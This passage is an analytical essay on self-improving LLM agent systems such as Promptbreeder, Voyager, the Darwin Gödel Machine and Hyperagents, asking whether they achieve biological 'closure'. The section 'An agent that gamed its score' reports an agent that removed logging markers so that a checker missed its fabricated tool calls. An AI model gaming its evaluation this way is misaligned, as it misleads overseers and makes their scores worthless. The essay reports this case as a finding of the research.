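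The arrows from M to M and from P to P each lead from one text to a different text of the same kind. If each text had its own node, these arrows would form lines of descent with no cycles, like those in the archive of Meta Agent Search.

Task prompts (P) and worked answers (W) form a loop. A task prompt shapes a worked answer, and the Lamarckian operator then gives the model correct answers and has it guess the instruction that led to them. The guess becomes a new task prompt. However, the other operators write task prompts without any worked answers, so P doesn't depend on W. Fernando and colleagues consider the Lamarckian operator critical when the problem description is missing or misleading. But in their experiments without a description, the designers supplied sample inputs and outputs to start from.

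There is no arrow from P to M, because the model never reads a task prompt when it writes a mutation prompt. Task prompts affect mutation prompts only through selection, since the harness copies a unit's mutation prompt whenever its task prompts win. Selection changes how many copies of a mutation prompt there are, but not its wording. A defender of closure could call this a dependence, because Montévil and Mossio count the number of enzyme molecules as a feature that can depend on another constraint, but one copy of a mutation prompt is enough to rewrite a prompt.

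The operators also make it fairly clear that the population would recover from a deletion test. If somebody deleted every task prompt and mutation prompt halfway through a run, the model could write new ones from the designers' problem description, thinking styles and phrase about 100 hints. The population would grow back from these texts, as a chain does. It could even grow back without H, since zero-order hyper-mutation doesn't use H and succeeded more often than the operator that does.

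Fernando and colleagues list the six most successful mutation prompts from a GSM8K run. The best one produced a better task prompt 24.13% of the time, and it is H with "summarise" spelled the British way. They don't explain how it got into the population, though the model may have copied its own instruction. Another is almost word for word one of the designers' starting prompts, and two more repeat the phrase about 100 hints. So four of the six are the designers' own texts or close copies. The other two are requests to simplify the instruction, which the model could probably have generated without a long line of earlier mutation prompts.

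Removing any of the self-referential operators lowered scores in nearly all of the ablation tests, so they do help the search.

### The regress of writers

Suppose the designers added a prompt that told the model how to rewrite H. H would then change during a run, but the new prompt would be fixed. If P₀ is the task prompt, P₁ the mutation prompt, P₂ the hyper-mutation prompt and so on, each prompt rewrites the one below it:

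Pₖ′ = LLM(Pₖ₊₁ + Pₖ)

Under this rule, every prompt except the top one has a writer, however many levels there are. Adding a level only moves the fixed instruction up. An infinite series of levels would avoid this, but nobody can build one. The only alternative is for something at a lower level to write the top prompt.

The model could also use H to rewrite H, if the harness supplied two copies, one as the instruction and one as the text to improve. That would remove the need for another level, but a text that depends only on itself is not a closed set.

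### Rosen's answer for organisms

Robert Rosen faced the same regress in the late 1950s, when he asked what repairs the parts of an organism that do the repairing. In his metabolism-repair systems, metabolism is a map f that turns materials A into products B. Rosen called A the material cause and f the efficient cause, which constrains the flow from A to B (Mossio 2013, *Closure, causal*). This distinction is close to the one between an input and a constraint.

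In a cell, enzymes do the work of f, and they break down. The cell therefore needs a repair map, Φ (phi), that makes f again from the products in B. But Φ wears out as well, so there has to be a third map, β (beta), that restores Φ. If Map(X, Y) is the set of maps from X to Y, then:

```
f : A → B                             f(a) = b
Φ : B → Map(A, B)                     Φ(b) = f
β : Map(A, B) → Map(B, Map(A, B))     β(f) = Φ
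```

Something now has to restore β. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes a choice between an infinite regress and a network that collectively repairs its own repair mechanisms. Rosen took the second option by setting β equal to a member of B, the set of products of metabolism. Metabolism then produces β, β restores Φ, and Φ restores metabolism. He called this closure to efficient causation.

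For this to work, a product b has to determine a map that leads from f back to Φ. Rosen's device for this was the evaluation map, which takes a repair map and returns what it makes out of b:

ε_b(Φ) = Φ(b) = f

This step is reversible if no two of the available repair maps give the same result when applied to b, because b and f then determine which repair map was used. The reverse step takes f to Φ, as β must, and is fixed once b is given. So β = ε_b⁻¹, and the system needs no further part to supply it.

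The condition is demanding even with only two products, b₁ and b₂, and two possible metabolisms, f₁ and f₂. A repair map assigns a metabolism to each product, so there are four possible maps. Two of them turn b₁ into f₁ and differ only in what they do with b₂, so knowing that b₁ led to f₁ doesn't settle which one repaired the system. The reverse step exists only if the organism can't realise both maps, and nothing in the mathematics prevents it from realising both.

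*An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) makes the related criticism that β only has to turn f into Φ, and that Rosen's later discussions of β never use the fact that he built it from evaluation maps. It concludes that the existence of β does not follow from the architecture of these systems, and proposes treating it as a postulate about living things. *Modelling Early Transitions* notes that requiring uniqueness is stronger than requiring a network to repair itself, and finds it puzzling that Rosen never worked through an example in chemical notation.

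If the critics are right, Rosen showed what a system needs to escape the regress, but not that organisms must have it. Finding out whether a particular system has a β then requires examining that system. This is easier for Promptbreeder than for a cell, since its designers published the algorithm.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) follows Rosen in contrasting organisms with mechanisms, whose organisation comes from a designer or some other outside source. It argues that no computational description can fully capture closure. But according to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Mossio and colleagues found an expression in the lambda calculus, a basic formal language for computation, that solves Rosen's equations. So the equations' circular form does not in itself prevent them from being written as a program.

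### The arrow Promptbreeder lacks

Promptbreeder fits Rosen's scheme fairly well if A is the old task prompts and B is the new ones. The mutation prompt corresponds to f, because it shapes how old task prompts become new ones. H corresponds to Φ, because it shapes how the model produces mutation prompts. The match between H and Φ is loose, since H works on old mutation prompts, whereas Φ works on the products in B. Promptbreeder has no β, because nothing restores or rewrites H.

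Rosen's solution would be for a product at the bottom to do this, which means adding an arrow from P to H to form the ring H → M → P → H. But it's hard to see how a prompt for solving maths problems could help a model write better instructions for editing instructions. The prompt "SOLUTION", for example, doesn't seem to contain anything that would help. The arrow would make more sense if the task were to write prompts, because a good task prompt would then contain advice that also applied to H. Later designers have tried to make the top level editable in other systems.

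A shorter ring would need an arrow from M to H. This is more plausible because the best mutation prompt in the GSM8K run had the same wording as H, so one text can evidently work at both levels. The harness could let mutation prompts rewrite H, or it could drop H and let them rewrite one another.

In either case, the new arrow would not be enough, because the mutation prompts don't depend on H as long as the model can write them from the problem description and a thinking style. The designers would have to remove the operators that do this, or show that some important feature of the mutation prompts appears only when H has evolved. They would also have to deal with the model's own abilities. Fernando and colleagues describe a simpler kind of system in which a model varies a prompt without a mutation prompt, so the task prompts may not need M either.

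Even a ring that passed these tests would not meet Rosen's standard. Many different instructions could lead a model to write the same mutation prompt, so M would not determine H as his uniqueness condition requires. According to Mossio, Rosen also requires a closed path to include every efficient cause in the system, so the frozen model and the evaluator, which lie outside the ring, would rule out closure. Under Montévil and Mossio's definition, both can remain outside as external constraints and there is no uniqueness condition, so Promptbreeder could in principle reach closure in their sense.

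### Meta Context Engineering

Ye, He and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent two-level system in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*. Unlike in Promptbreeder, the upper agent can read what the lower one has produced. The upper agent, called the meta agent, writes a "skill" for the lower one, the base agent. The skill is a folder of instructions and code for learning from past mistakes. The base agent writes "context" for a third model, which answers the questions. This context consists of reference files and a short program that chooses which passages the model sees with each question.

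In each round, the meta agent reviews the earlier skills, the contexts they led to and the scores, then writes a new skill. The base agent follows it to revise the best context so far. The harness keeps the revised context only if it scores better on validation questions. For example, the best skill for labelling figures in financial reports has eight phases. Its instructions include sorting the model's errors by the kind of reasoning that failed and turning them into general rules.

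The meta agent can write only to the skills folder. The instructions in its prompt, which include three example skills, stay as the designers wrote them. Both agents' tools, the scoring and the rule for choosing between contexts also stay fixed.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on tasks from finance, chemistry, medicine, law and AI safety. Its average relative improvement over the plain model was 89.1%, compared with 70.7% for ACE, the best competing method, which uses a fixed procedure to update context. More than half of the system's average comes from the chemistry task, where accuracy rose from 6% to 20% (ACE reached 18%). On the finance task, accuracy rose from 58% to 75%, compared with 71% for ACE, and training took 1.9 hours, compared with 25.8 for ACE.

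In the graph, G is the meta agent's prompt, K1 and K2 are successive skills, and C1 and C2 are the contexts they lead to.

```
G  → K1, K2
K1 → C1, K2
C1 → K2, C2
K2 → C2
```

Skills help produce contexts, and contexts help produce later skills, so a graph with one node for each kind has a cycle. G is outside this cycle, just as H is outside the cycle in Promptbreeder. Whether the cycle amounts to closure depends on whether skills and contexts need each other.

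An ablation study on the finance task suggests that they don't. Without any skill, the base agent still wrote a context that brought accuracy to 73%. Accuracy was 71% with one skill, which the meta agent wrote from the task description before there were any contexts to read. The full system reached 75%, only two more correct answers than the version without skills on the 100-question test.

Ye and colleagues also ran an online version, in which the system learns from the test questions as it answers them. There they compared a base agent with one fixed skill to one with none. The agent with the skill had the higher average gain, mainly because it got two more chemistry questions out of 100 right, but the agent without a skill did better on medicine, law and AI safety.

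## Tool libraries built from earlier tools

In Promptbreeder and Meta Context Engineering, the model could often write a good prompt or context without the older texts. Programs can depend more strictly on one another, because a program that calls another by name fails if the other is missing. Some agents write programs and save them in a library, so that later agents can call them as tools or read them as examples. Developers often call the saved items "skills", whether they contain code, written instructions or both.

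### How Voyager builds on a saved skill

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) built an early library of this kind for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. GPT-4 controls a character by writing JavaScript programs. The researchers supplied basic functions for actions such as mining a block or crafting an item, and GPT-4 combines these into skills.

A skill starts as a task proposed by one agent, which reads what the character is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks have succeeded or failed so far, and picks something new that isn't too hard. If the character has nothing, the task may be to get a wood log. The harness then looks up the five most relevant skills in the library and adds them to the prompt of a second agent, which writes a program for the task, such as `mineWoodLog`.

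The harness runs the program in the game and returns any errors and progress messages. A third agent, the critic, compares the character's state with the task. If the task isn't done, the critic suggests what to change and the second agent rewrites the program. After four failed attempts, the first agent proposes another task. If the critic approves the result, the harness adds the program to the library with a short description that it later uses to find the program.

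Another skill, `craftWoodenPlanks`, reuses `mineWoodLog`. It checks whether the character has any of seven kinds of log. If not, it calls `mineWoodLog` and then tries to make planks.

The version of `craftWoodenPlanks` that Wang and colleagues published has a bug. It checks which kind of log the character has before mining, but not after. If the character starts without a log, the program can't determine which planks to make, and the crafting step fails. The critic receives the character's state but not the code, so it may have approved the program after a run in which the character already had a log. The published algorithm has a step for adding skills but none for correcting or deleting them.

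The library still made the agent faster. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put the character in a new world with no possessions and gave it four new tasks. They ran each task three times, with a limit of 50 rounds of prompting. The table gives the average number of rounds.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one run failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
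| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

GPT-4 could usually write the programs from the basic functions alone, although it took longer. Harder tasks may require saved skills. In longer runs, the agent made a diamond tool in one run out of three with the library and in none without it, but three runs are too few to be sure.

### Calling a tool and helping to make it

`craftWoodenPlanks` calls `mineWoodLog` while running, and GPT-4 had `mineWoodLog` available while writing `craftWoodenPlanks`. Only the second relation can be a dependence between constraints, because the old skill then shapes the process that makes the new one. During a call, both programs shape what the character does, but neither makes or repairs the other.

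A deletion test separates the two. If `mineWoodLog` were deleted today, `craftWoodenPlanks` would fail whenever it needed a log, but its code would remain intact. If `mineWoodLog` had been deleted before GPT-4 wrote `craftWoodenPlanks`, GPT-4 would have written different code, probably using the basic mining function. So the line that calls `mineWoodLog` exists only because that function was already there, but the agent could probably have made planks without it.

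A saved skill can help to produce a program that never calls it, if GPT-4 copies a technique from the skill into the program. Two programs can also call each other although neither helped to produce the other, if a programmer wrote both. A diagram of the calls would then contain a loop.

### Four tools, with and without revision

Suppose a company's agents process scanned invoices and write four tools, one after another:

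- `search` finds a phrase in the scans.
- `extract` copies the amount due from an invoice. To write it, an agent used `search` to collect examples of how suppliers print the amount.
- `match` pairs each amount with a payment in the bank records. To write it, an agent ran `extract` to see what the amounts look like.
- `gaps` lists payments that have no invoice. To write it, an agent ran `match` to see what kinds of payment were left over.

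```
search → extract → match → gaps
```

An append-only library, where agents can add tools but never change them, can't contain a loop. If the tools are numbered in the order they were added, any tool that helps an agent write tool 5 must already be there, so its number is lower than 5, and nobody changes tool 5 afterwards. Every arrow therefore runs from a lower number to a higher one, and a path along the arrows can never return to its start. A library of 1,000 tools could have up to 499,500 arrows and still have no loop, and therefore no closed set.

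The argument assumes that agents finish each tool before starting the next. If an agent drafted two tools together and used each to improve the other, the drafts could form a loop before either entered the library.

Now suppose that agents can revise old tools. `gaps` lists some payments whose invoices are in the folder after all. An agent looks at those scans and finds that the scanner has read "Total" as "Tota1", which is why `search` missed them. The agent rewrites `search` to allow for such errors, adding an arrow from the newest tool to the oldest:

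```
search → extract → match → gaps → search
```

One revision is not enough for closure, though, because the events so far form a chain of five items in which the last only shares a name with the first. For the tools to sustain one another, the new `search` has to help an agent produce a new `extract`, perhaps by finding invoice layouts that the old rules don't cover. The new `extract` then has to lead, through `match` and `gaps`, to the next revision of `search`.

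Each tool also has to be necessary for the next. An agent might have noticed "Tota1" by reading a few scans at random, in which case `search` doesn't depend on `gaps`. A researcher could check this by keeping `gaps` out of the library and seeing whether any agent still makes the correction.

It also matters whether the new version replaces the old one. If the agent saved it as `search2` and left `search` alone, the library would still be append-only, and any tool that calls `search` would keep using the faulty version. (If every agent and tool switched to `search2`, the agents would have replaced `search` in all but name.)

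One skill in the Voyager paper is labelled `smeltFiveRawIronV2`, but its main function is named `smeltFiveRawIron`. Wang and colleagues don't say whether it replaced an earlier version. If it did, the skill library was not strictly append-only. Even then, a loop would have formed only if GPT-4 wrote the second version with the help of a skill that depended on the first.

### Tools that last for one task

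*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent revise its tools as well as write them, but only within a single task. The agent fixes problems in existing software. It starts with a harness of about 100 lines and can only run commands in bash, a standard command line. A tool is any script the agent writes and can then run.

In the initial prompt, Xia and colleagues tell the agent to write at least a simple tool for editing files. After each command, the harness reminds it to consider whether another tool would help. They prefer this to having the agent write all its tools at the start because an agent often discovers what it needs only while working. In one task, for example, the agent wrote a program to display library catalogue records in readable form so that it could understand the test files.

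Agent-written tools can also be safer than bash commands. The bash command `sed` reports success even when it can't find the text to replace, whereas one of the editing tools the agent wrote prints a warning.

Xia and colleagues tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it solved 75.4%, compared with 70.6% for the same basic agent without custom tools. The average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. On SWE-Bench-Pro, it solved 45.8%, slightly more than the 43.6% solved by SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of human-written code.

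They also ran an ablation study on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems. The agent solved 62% without custom tools, 64% when only the initial prompt mentioned them, and 76% with the reminders as well. The reminders only slightly raised the number of tools, from 2.92 to 3.28 per problem, so any benefit probably came from better tools. But the rise from 64% to 76% is only six problems, and custom tools helped much less on the full set.

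GPT-5-Nano, a weaker model, fell from 44% to 14% when given the same freedom. Xia and colleagues found that it often misunderstood the purpose of custom tools and got stuck.

According to Xia and colleagues, the agent often modifies its tools, although the reminder is only about creating them. The agent decides when to do so. A loop could therefore form within one task if the agent used its search tool to find a fault in its editor and the editor to correct the search tool, but Xia and colleagues describe no such case. Even then, neither tool would be necessary for the other, because the agent could do both jobs with bash, which it uses to write its first tools.

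The harness discards the tools when the task ends, so a tool from one task can't help make or repair a tool in the next. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks. Even then, loops across tasks would be possible only if later agents could rewrite the tools earlier agents had saved.

### Libraries that several agents share

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that unreliable tools can corrupt an agent's later behaviour as it keeps retrieving them. One remedy is to check tools before they enter the library, as AgentOrchestra does by validating and registering each new tool. Ren and colleagues also treat Voyager's cycle of running and rewriting a program as a basic form of tool refinement. In both systems this work happens before the new tool enters the library, so it does not make an older tool depend on a newer one.

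*SkillClaw* (2026) describes a library whose contents can change later. Agents that belong to different users can load skills from it, and the system uploads records of their sessions. A central engine periodically reads them, updates the library and sends the new versions to every agent. The agents don't need to coordinate with one another.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes the engine as an agent that can refine existing skills as well as create new ones, and that tests candidate versions in users' environments before accepting them. The survey describes Uni-Skill, a system for robots, as expanding its library but not yet having a mature way to revise old entries.

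*SkillFocus* (2026) covers a simpler case, in which an agent uses one skill for a whole set of tasks and the system revises that skill in rounds. The systems differ in what can change after saving and in who decides:

| System | What can change after saving | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | nothing, in the published algorithm | the critic approves additions |
| Live-SWE-agent | any custom tool, until the task ends | the agent that uses the tools |
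| Uni-Skill | mainly the number of skills | a planner that detects missing skills |
| SkillClaw | any skill | the central engine, after validation |
| SkillFocus | the one shared skill | validation of each candidate |

SkillClaw could produce a loop. Suppose one skill explains how to read spreadsheets and another explains how to write reports. In the session records, reports often misstate dates from spreadsheets, so the engine rewrites the report skill. In later records, the new reports lack currencies, so the engine rewrites the spreadsheet skill to preserve currencies.

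```
spreadsheet skill → first records  → report skill
report skill      → later records → spreadsheet skill
```

Each skill shapes the sessions that produce one set of records, and those records, which the engine only reads, shape the other skill. The skills are less likely to need each other. The engine can create skills from records of agents' ordinary work, so it could probably refill an emptied library from sessions in which agents had no skills to load. *SkillFocus* can start with an empty skill, so it doesn't require an earlier one. It also revises only one skill, which can't form a closed set by itself.

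The spreadsheet skill might still depend on the report skill for a feature such as the instruction to keep currencies. A researcher could test this by withholding the report skill.

In a large library, it would be hard to decide which skills to withhold. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a system that could help by showing where a dependence is most likely. The system divides the record of each task into subtasks and identifies which skill knowledge the agent used and what was responsible for each outcome.

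## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, where agents rewrite their own rewriting

Agents that revise their tools usually leave the program that does the revising unchanged, but the Darwin Gödel Machine can revise that program too. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that works on other people's software during tests and on its own code between tests. The name comes from the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical agent, so Zhang and colleagues make the change first and then measure its effect on a benchmark.

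### How a coding agent rewrites itself

A run starts with one simple agent, which has a frozen model and two tools. One tool runs bash commands. The other views files and edits them, but only by replacing the whole file. The harness puts this agent in an archive. Then, in each of 80 iterations, it makes a new agent by having one from the archive modify its own code.

The harness chooses the parent at random, with weights that favour agents with high scores and few children. If α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, the weight is:

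w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

A childless agent that solved 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solved 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so the first is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the first has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1 and it is only about twice as likely as the second. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being chosen, so the search can return to an old version that once looked unpromising.

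A separate model, OpenAI's o1, decides what to change in the parent. It reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the benchmark's private tests, which the parent can't see while it is being tested. It then picks one general improvement and writes it up as a request like those software developers send one another. The designers wrote o1's prompt, which includes advice such as keeping tools general and avoiding loops that might never end, and no agent can change this step.

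The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The harness tests the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it passes. It discards any child that doesn't run or can no longer edit code, since such a child could have no descendants, and adds the rest to the archive.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks used for testing, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full version of Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of the system. The table gives each version's best score on the tasks used during the search, and the share of its children that could still edit code.

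| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent writes every child | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Child replaces parent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

One of the most fruitful changes was a new editing command in agent 24 of the SWE-bench run, which replaces one exact passage in a file and returns an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Many later agents descend from agent 24. An agent uses the same editing tool to repair other people's software and to write its children, so the tool is a constraint on both processes. The agents in Meta Agent Search had no such role, because they answered questions and did not design other agents.

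The last column of the table is more useful for testing closure than the benchmark scores are, because it measures whether the system can keep producing agents that produce agents, rather than how well each agent performs. When the first agent wrote every child, about 26 of the 80 children could still edit code, compared with about 41 in the full system. The evolved tools and procedures therefore made working children more common, but the designers' original agent could also produce some.

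### An agent that gamed its score

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system for 150 iterations with a different goal, which was to reduce fake tool calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without calling the tool, when its input grew very long. Agents scored higher the less they did this, up to a maximum of 2.0.

To detect invented tool calls, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's own code put special markers in the log whenever it used a tool. If the model's plain text contained such a marker, the model was imitating a tool call. Agent 96 reduced the problem and scored 1.67. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, because it had removed the markers from the log, so the checker detected no invented calls although the model still made them. Zhang and colleagues had told the agents not to change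 the markers and had hidden the checking code from them. This kind of gaming was more frequent when they left the code visible.

Agent 114 never touched the checker, but the checker depended partly on the agent's own files. The evaluator in this experiment was therefore partly inside the set from the start, by Montévil and Mossio's rule for external constraints. This dependence made the score worthless, which shows that more dependence between a system's parts is not always an improvement.

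### One program that contains its own meta agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the coincidence that repairing software and rewriting an agent take the same skill. An agent that gets better at its coding tests therefore also gets better at producing child agents. If the task were writing poetry, getting better at it wouldn't make an agent better at rewriting code. Even in coding, the designers' fixed prompt for o1 determines what kind of request each parent agent receives.

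In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove both limits. (Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers.) A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies programs, in one program. The meta agent can edit every file of the hyperagent, including its own. This is their response to the regress of writers in Promptbreeder.

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple and omits the o1 step. Its task agent calls the model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a bash tool and a file editor, and its prompt has a single instruction, to modify any part of the code in a given folder. The meta agent also receives the location of past evaluation results and the number of iterations remaining.

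In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
archive = { (a0, score of a0) }
repeat for each iteration:
    choose parents from the archive
    for each parent a:
        a' = a.Modify(a, archive)
        s' = Evaluate(a', tasks)
        if a' is valid: add (a', s') to the archive
```

Here a0 is the first hyperagent, a is a parent and a' is its child. Everything except `Modify` belongs to the harness. The line that calls `Modify` names the parent twice. The first `a` is the program that runs, and the second is a copy of its code, which the program reads and changes. Under the definition, the running program is the constraint and the copy is the input. The parent stays unchanged in the archive. The meta agent can also read the rest of the archive, so a child may take ideas from agents other than its parent.

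Three systems differ only in how they make the child:

```
Hyperagents:            a' = a.Modify(a, archive)
fixed meta agent:       a' = a0.Modify(a, archive)
Darwin Gödel Machine:   instruction = InstrGen(a)
                        a' = a.Modify(a, instruction)
```

In the second system, the first hyperagent writes every child, so improvements to later meta agents have no effect. In the third, a fixed step called `InstrGen` writes the request.

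### Results on paper review and robot rewards

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 iterations on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward. The final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

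They ran every condition five times. The table gives the median test score of the best agents, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent held fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Child replaces parent, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
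| Darwin Gödel Machine, unadapted | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents' judgement improved. The first hyperagent scored zero because its answers weren't in the format the evaluator required, so part of the early gain came from learning to use that format. The model may have been able to judge papers all along. In one case Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. An agent with the right format and almost no judgement can therefore score about 0.5, so the gain in judgement is probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. For comparison, a reviewing agent designed by people scored 0.630.

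This problem affects the robot results less, although many of the first agent's reward functions failed to run. The full system's agents almost always made the robot jump, whereas those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often only made it stand tall. The full system had higher medians than the hand-adapted version on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the full system improved from 0.084 to 0.267, slightly below what the Darwin Gödel Machine had achieved with a procedure built for coding.

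### The fixed meta agent as a deletion test

The comparison with the fixed meta agent is close to a deletion test, because it removes every arrow from an evolved meta agent to a later hyperagent and leaves the rest of the system running. With only five runs per condition the results are uncertain, but on both tasks the full system's interval lies entirely above the fixed version's, so the loop in which meta agents improve meta agents clearly affects the outcome.

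Closure requires parts to depend on one another for their existence, not just affect one another. With the meta agent fixed, the system still produced new hyperagents, and the best of them scored 0.213 on the robot task, more than three times the first one's score. So the parts of later hyperagents didn't need an evolved meta agent to exist.

The fixed meta agent had a median score of 0.0 over five runs, so in at least three of them it failed to produce a reviewer that scored above zero. This is good evidence that the task agent's ability to return a usable verdict on a paper depends on an evolved meta agent, at least within 100 iterations. Closure would also require the task agent to write or repair some part of the meta agent, which it doesn't do. It reviews papers, and the meta agent reads the scores, much as an orchestrator reads a worker's report.

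The comparison also can't show whether an evolved prompt and an evolved tool inside the meta agent depend on each other. It restores the original prompt, tools and procedures all at once, and these already work as a set.

### Whether a meta agent works in a new field

The evolved meta agents contain several features that nobody asked for. One has code that reads recent evaluation results and adds a summary to the meta agent's prompt. Another plans large changes when many iterations remain and cautious ones near the end. The features also include a tracker that records scores across versions and a memory file in which the meta agent stores conclusions for later versions.

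To see whether such parts help outside the tasks they evolved on, Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on a new task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs and kept its meta agent fixed while it wrote up to 50 new task agents. They measured the gain in test score from the starting task agent to the best new one. The starting agents scored at or near zero. The original task agent's low score was again due to the format of its answers.

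They also moved each half of the hyperagent separately, and filled the gap with the original version of the other half.

| What they moved | Median gain over 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both halves | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the meta agent. This supports the arrow from meta agent to task agent, and it suggests that an evolved meta agent can work without the task agent it evolved with. When Zhang and colleagues transferred agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine in the same way, the median gain was 0.0, so ordinary practice at the earlier tasks doesn't explain the result.

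In a longer experiment, the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 iterations, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and runs that began with the original one reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), a difference that was not significant. An evolved meta agent provides a head start, but a system without one can evolve its own. In a deletion test, this would count as regrowth from the designers' first version.

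### What the designers keep fixed

An appendix to *Hyperagents* lists what the meta agent can and cannot edit. It can change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and order of steps in both halves of the program, as well as the number of calls to the model. Five things are out of reach:

- the evaluator
- the task data
- the underlying model
- the total number of iterations
- the rule for choosing parents

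Zhang and colleagues fixed these for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. Agent 114 illustrates the risk of gaming.

In a separate trial, the agents could edit the rule for choosing parents. The rule began as random choice, and each iteration used the newest hyperagent's version to select the next parents. In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a variant of a well-known formula that adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children. Some later versions also explored more widely when progress stalled.

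| Rule for choosing parents | Average test score on the two tasks |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable, random at the start | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Written by the designers | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The trial adds a possible loop to the graph, because the rule determines which agent writes the next version of the rule. The algorithm needs some way to choose a parent, but random choice is enough, since a system that used it also kept producing better hyperagents, from a starting average of 0.030.

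Zhang and colleagues write that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", and give hardware, the execution environment and the objective as examples. They regard Hyperagents as moving this boundary outward, and suggest that later systems could move it further, eventually as far as the hardware. A fixed boundary does not by itself rule out closure, because closure allows for external constraints.

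However, the remark treats hardware like the evaluator and the selection rule, even though hardware would run any program equally well and the other two determine which versions have descendants. Moving the boundary outward lets agents rewrite more parts, but that alone doesn't bring a system closer to closure, which depends on whether those parts need one another. A system with a fixed evaluator would have closure if it had three tools that could not exist without each other. Even a system that could edit everything down to its hardware would lack closure if it could replace each part without using the others.

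### A family tree of versions

Every iteration produces a new program with its own meta agent, although these are referred to above as a single "meta agent". Whether the dependency graph contains a loop depends on whether the successive versions count as one constraint or many.

If each version has its own node, the graph is a family tree, in which a child never produces its parent. In Hyperagents, some arrows also run between branches. For example, at iteration 66 in one run, the memory file contained a comparison of two earlier reviewers, one from generation 55 that was accurate but too harsh and one from generation 64 that was better balanced. It also contained a note that generation 66 was too lenient, accepting 94% of papers, and a stricter procedure. These arrows still run from older versions to newer ones, so, as with append-only libraries, the graph has no cycle and cannot contain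 a closed set.

Alternatively, a node can stand for a kind of part, such as the meta prompt, the editing tool or the memory. Suppose the meta prompt of version 1 leads the model to improve the editing tool. Version 2 uses the new editing tool to write code for a memory, and version 3 consults its memory to rewrite the meta prompt. The same three events then give two different graphs:

```
by version:  prompt 1 → editing tool 2 → memory 3 → prompt 4
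by kind:     prompt → editing tool → memory → prompt
```

Hyperagents might have closure, but only if its versions are grouped by kind, so a claim that it does has to include a reason for grouping them that way.

In some systems, there is good reason to treat successive versions as one node. If every molecule in a cell had its own node, the cell's graph wouldn't have a cycle either. A ribosome helps to make an enzyme, and enzymes help to make later ribosomes, but no ribosome is made by an enzyme that it made itself. Biologists find the loop only because they treat the ribosomes as one constraint that lasts while its molecules are replaced. Requiring a separate node for each version would therefore rule out closure in cells too.

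Old and new ribosomes work side by side in one cell, whereas each hyperagent is a complete program with its own prompt, tools and memory code. Treating a parent's and a child's editing tools as one constraint is more like treating a mother's and her daughter's livers as one organ.

### One agent that changes or many that reproduce

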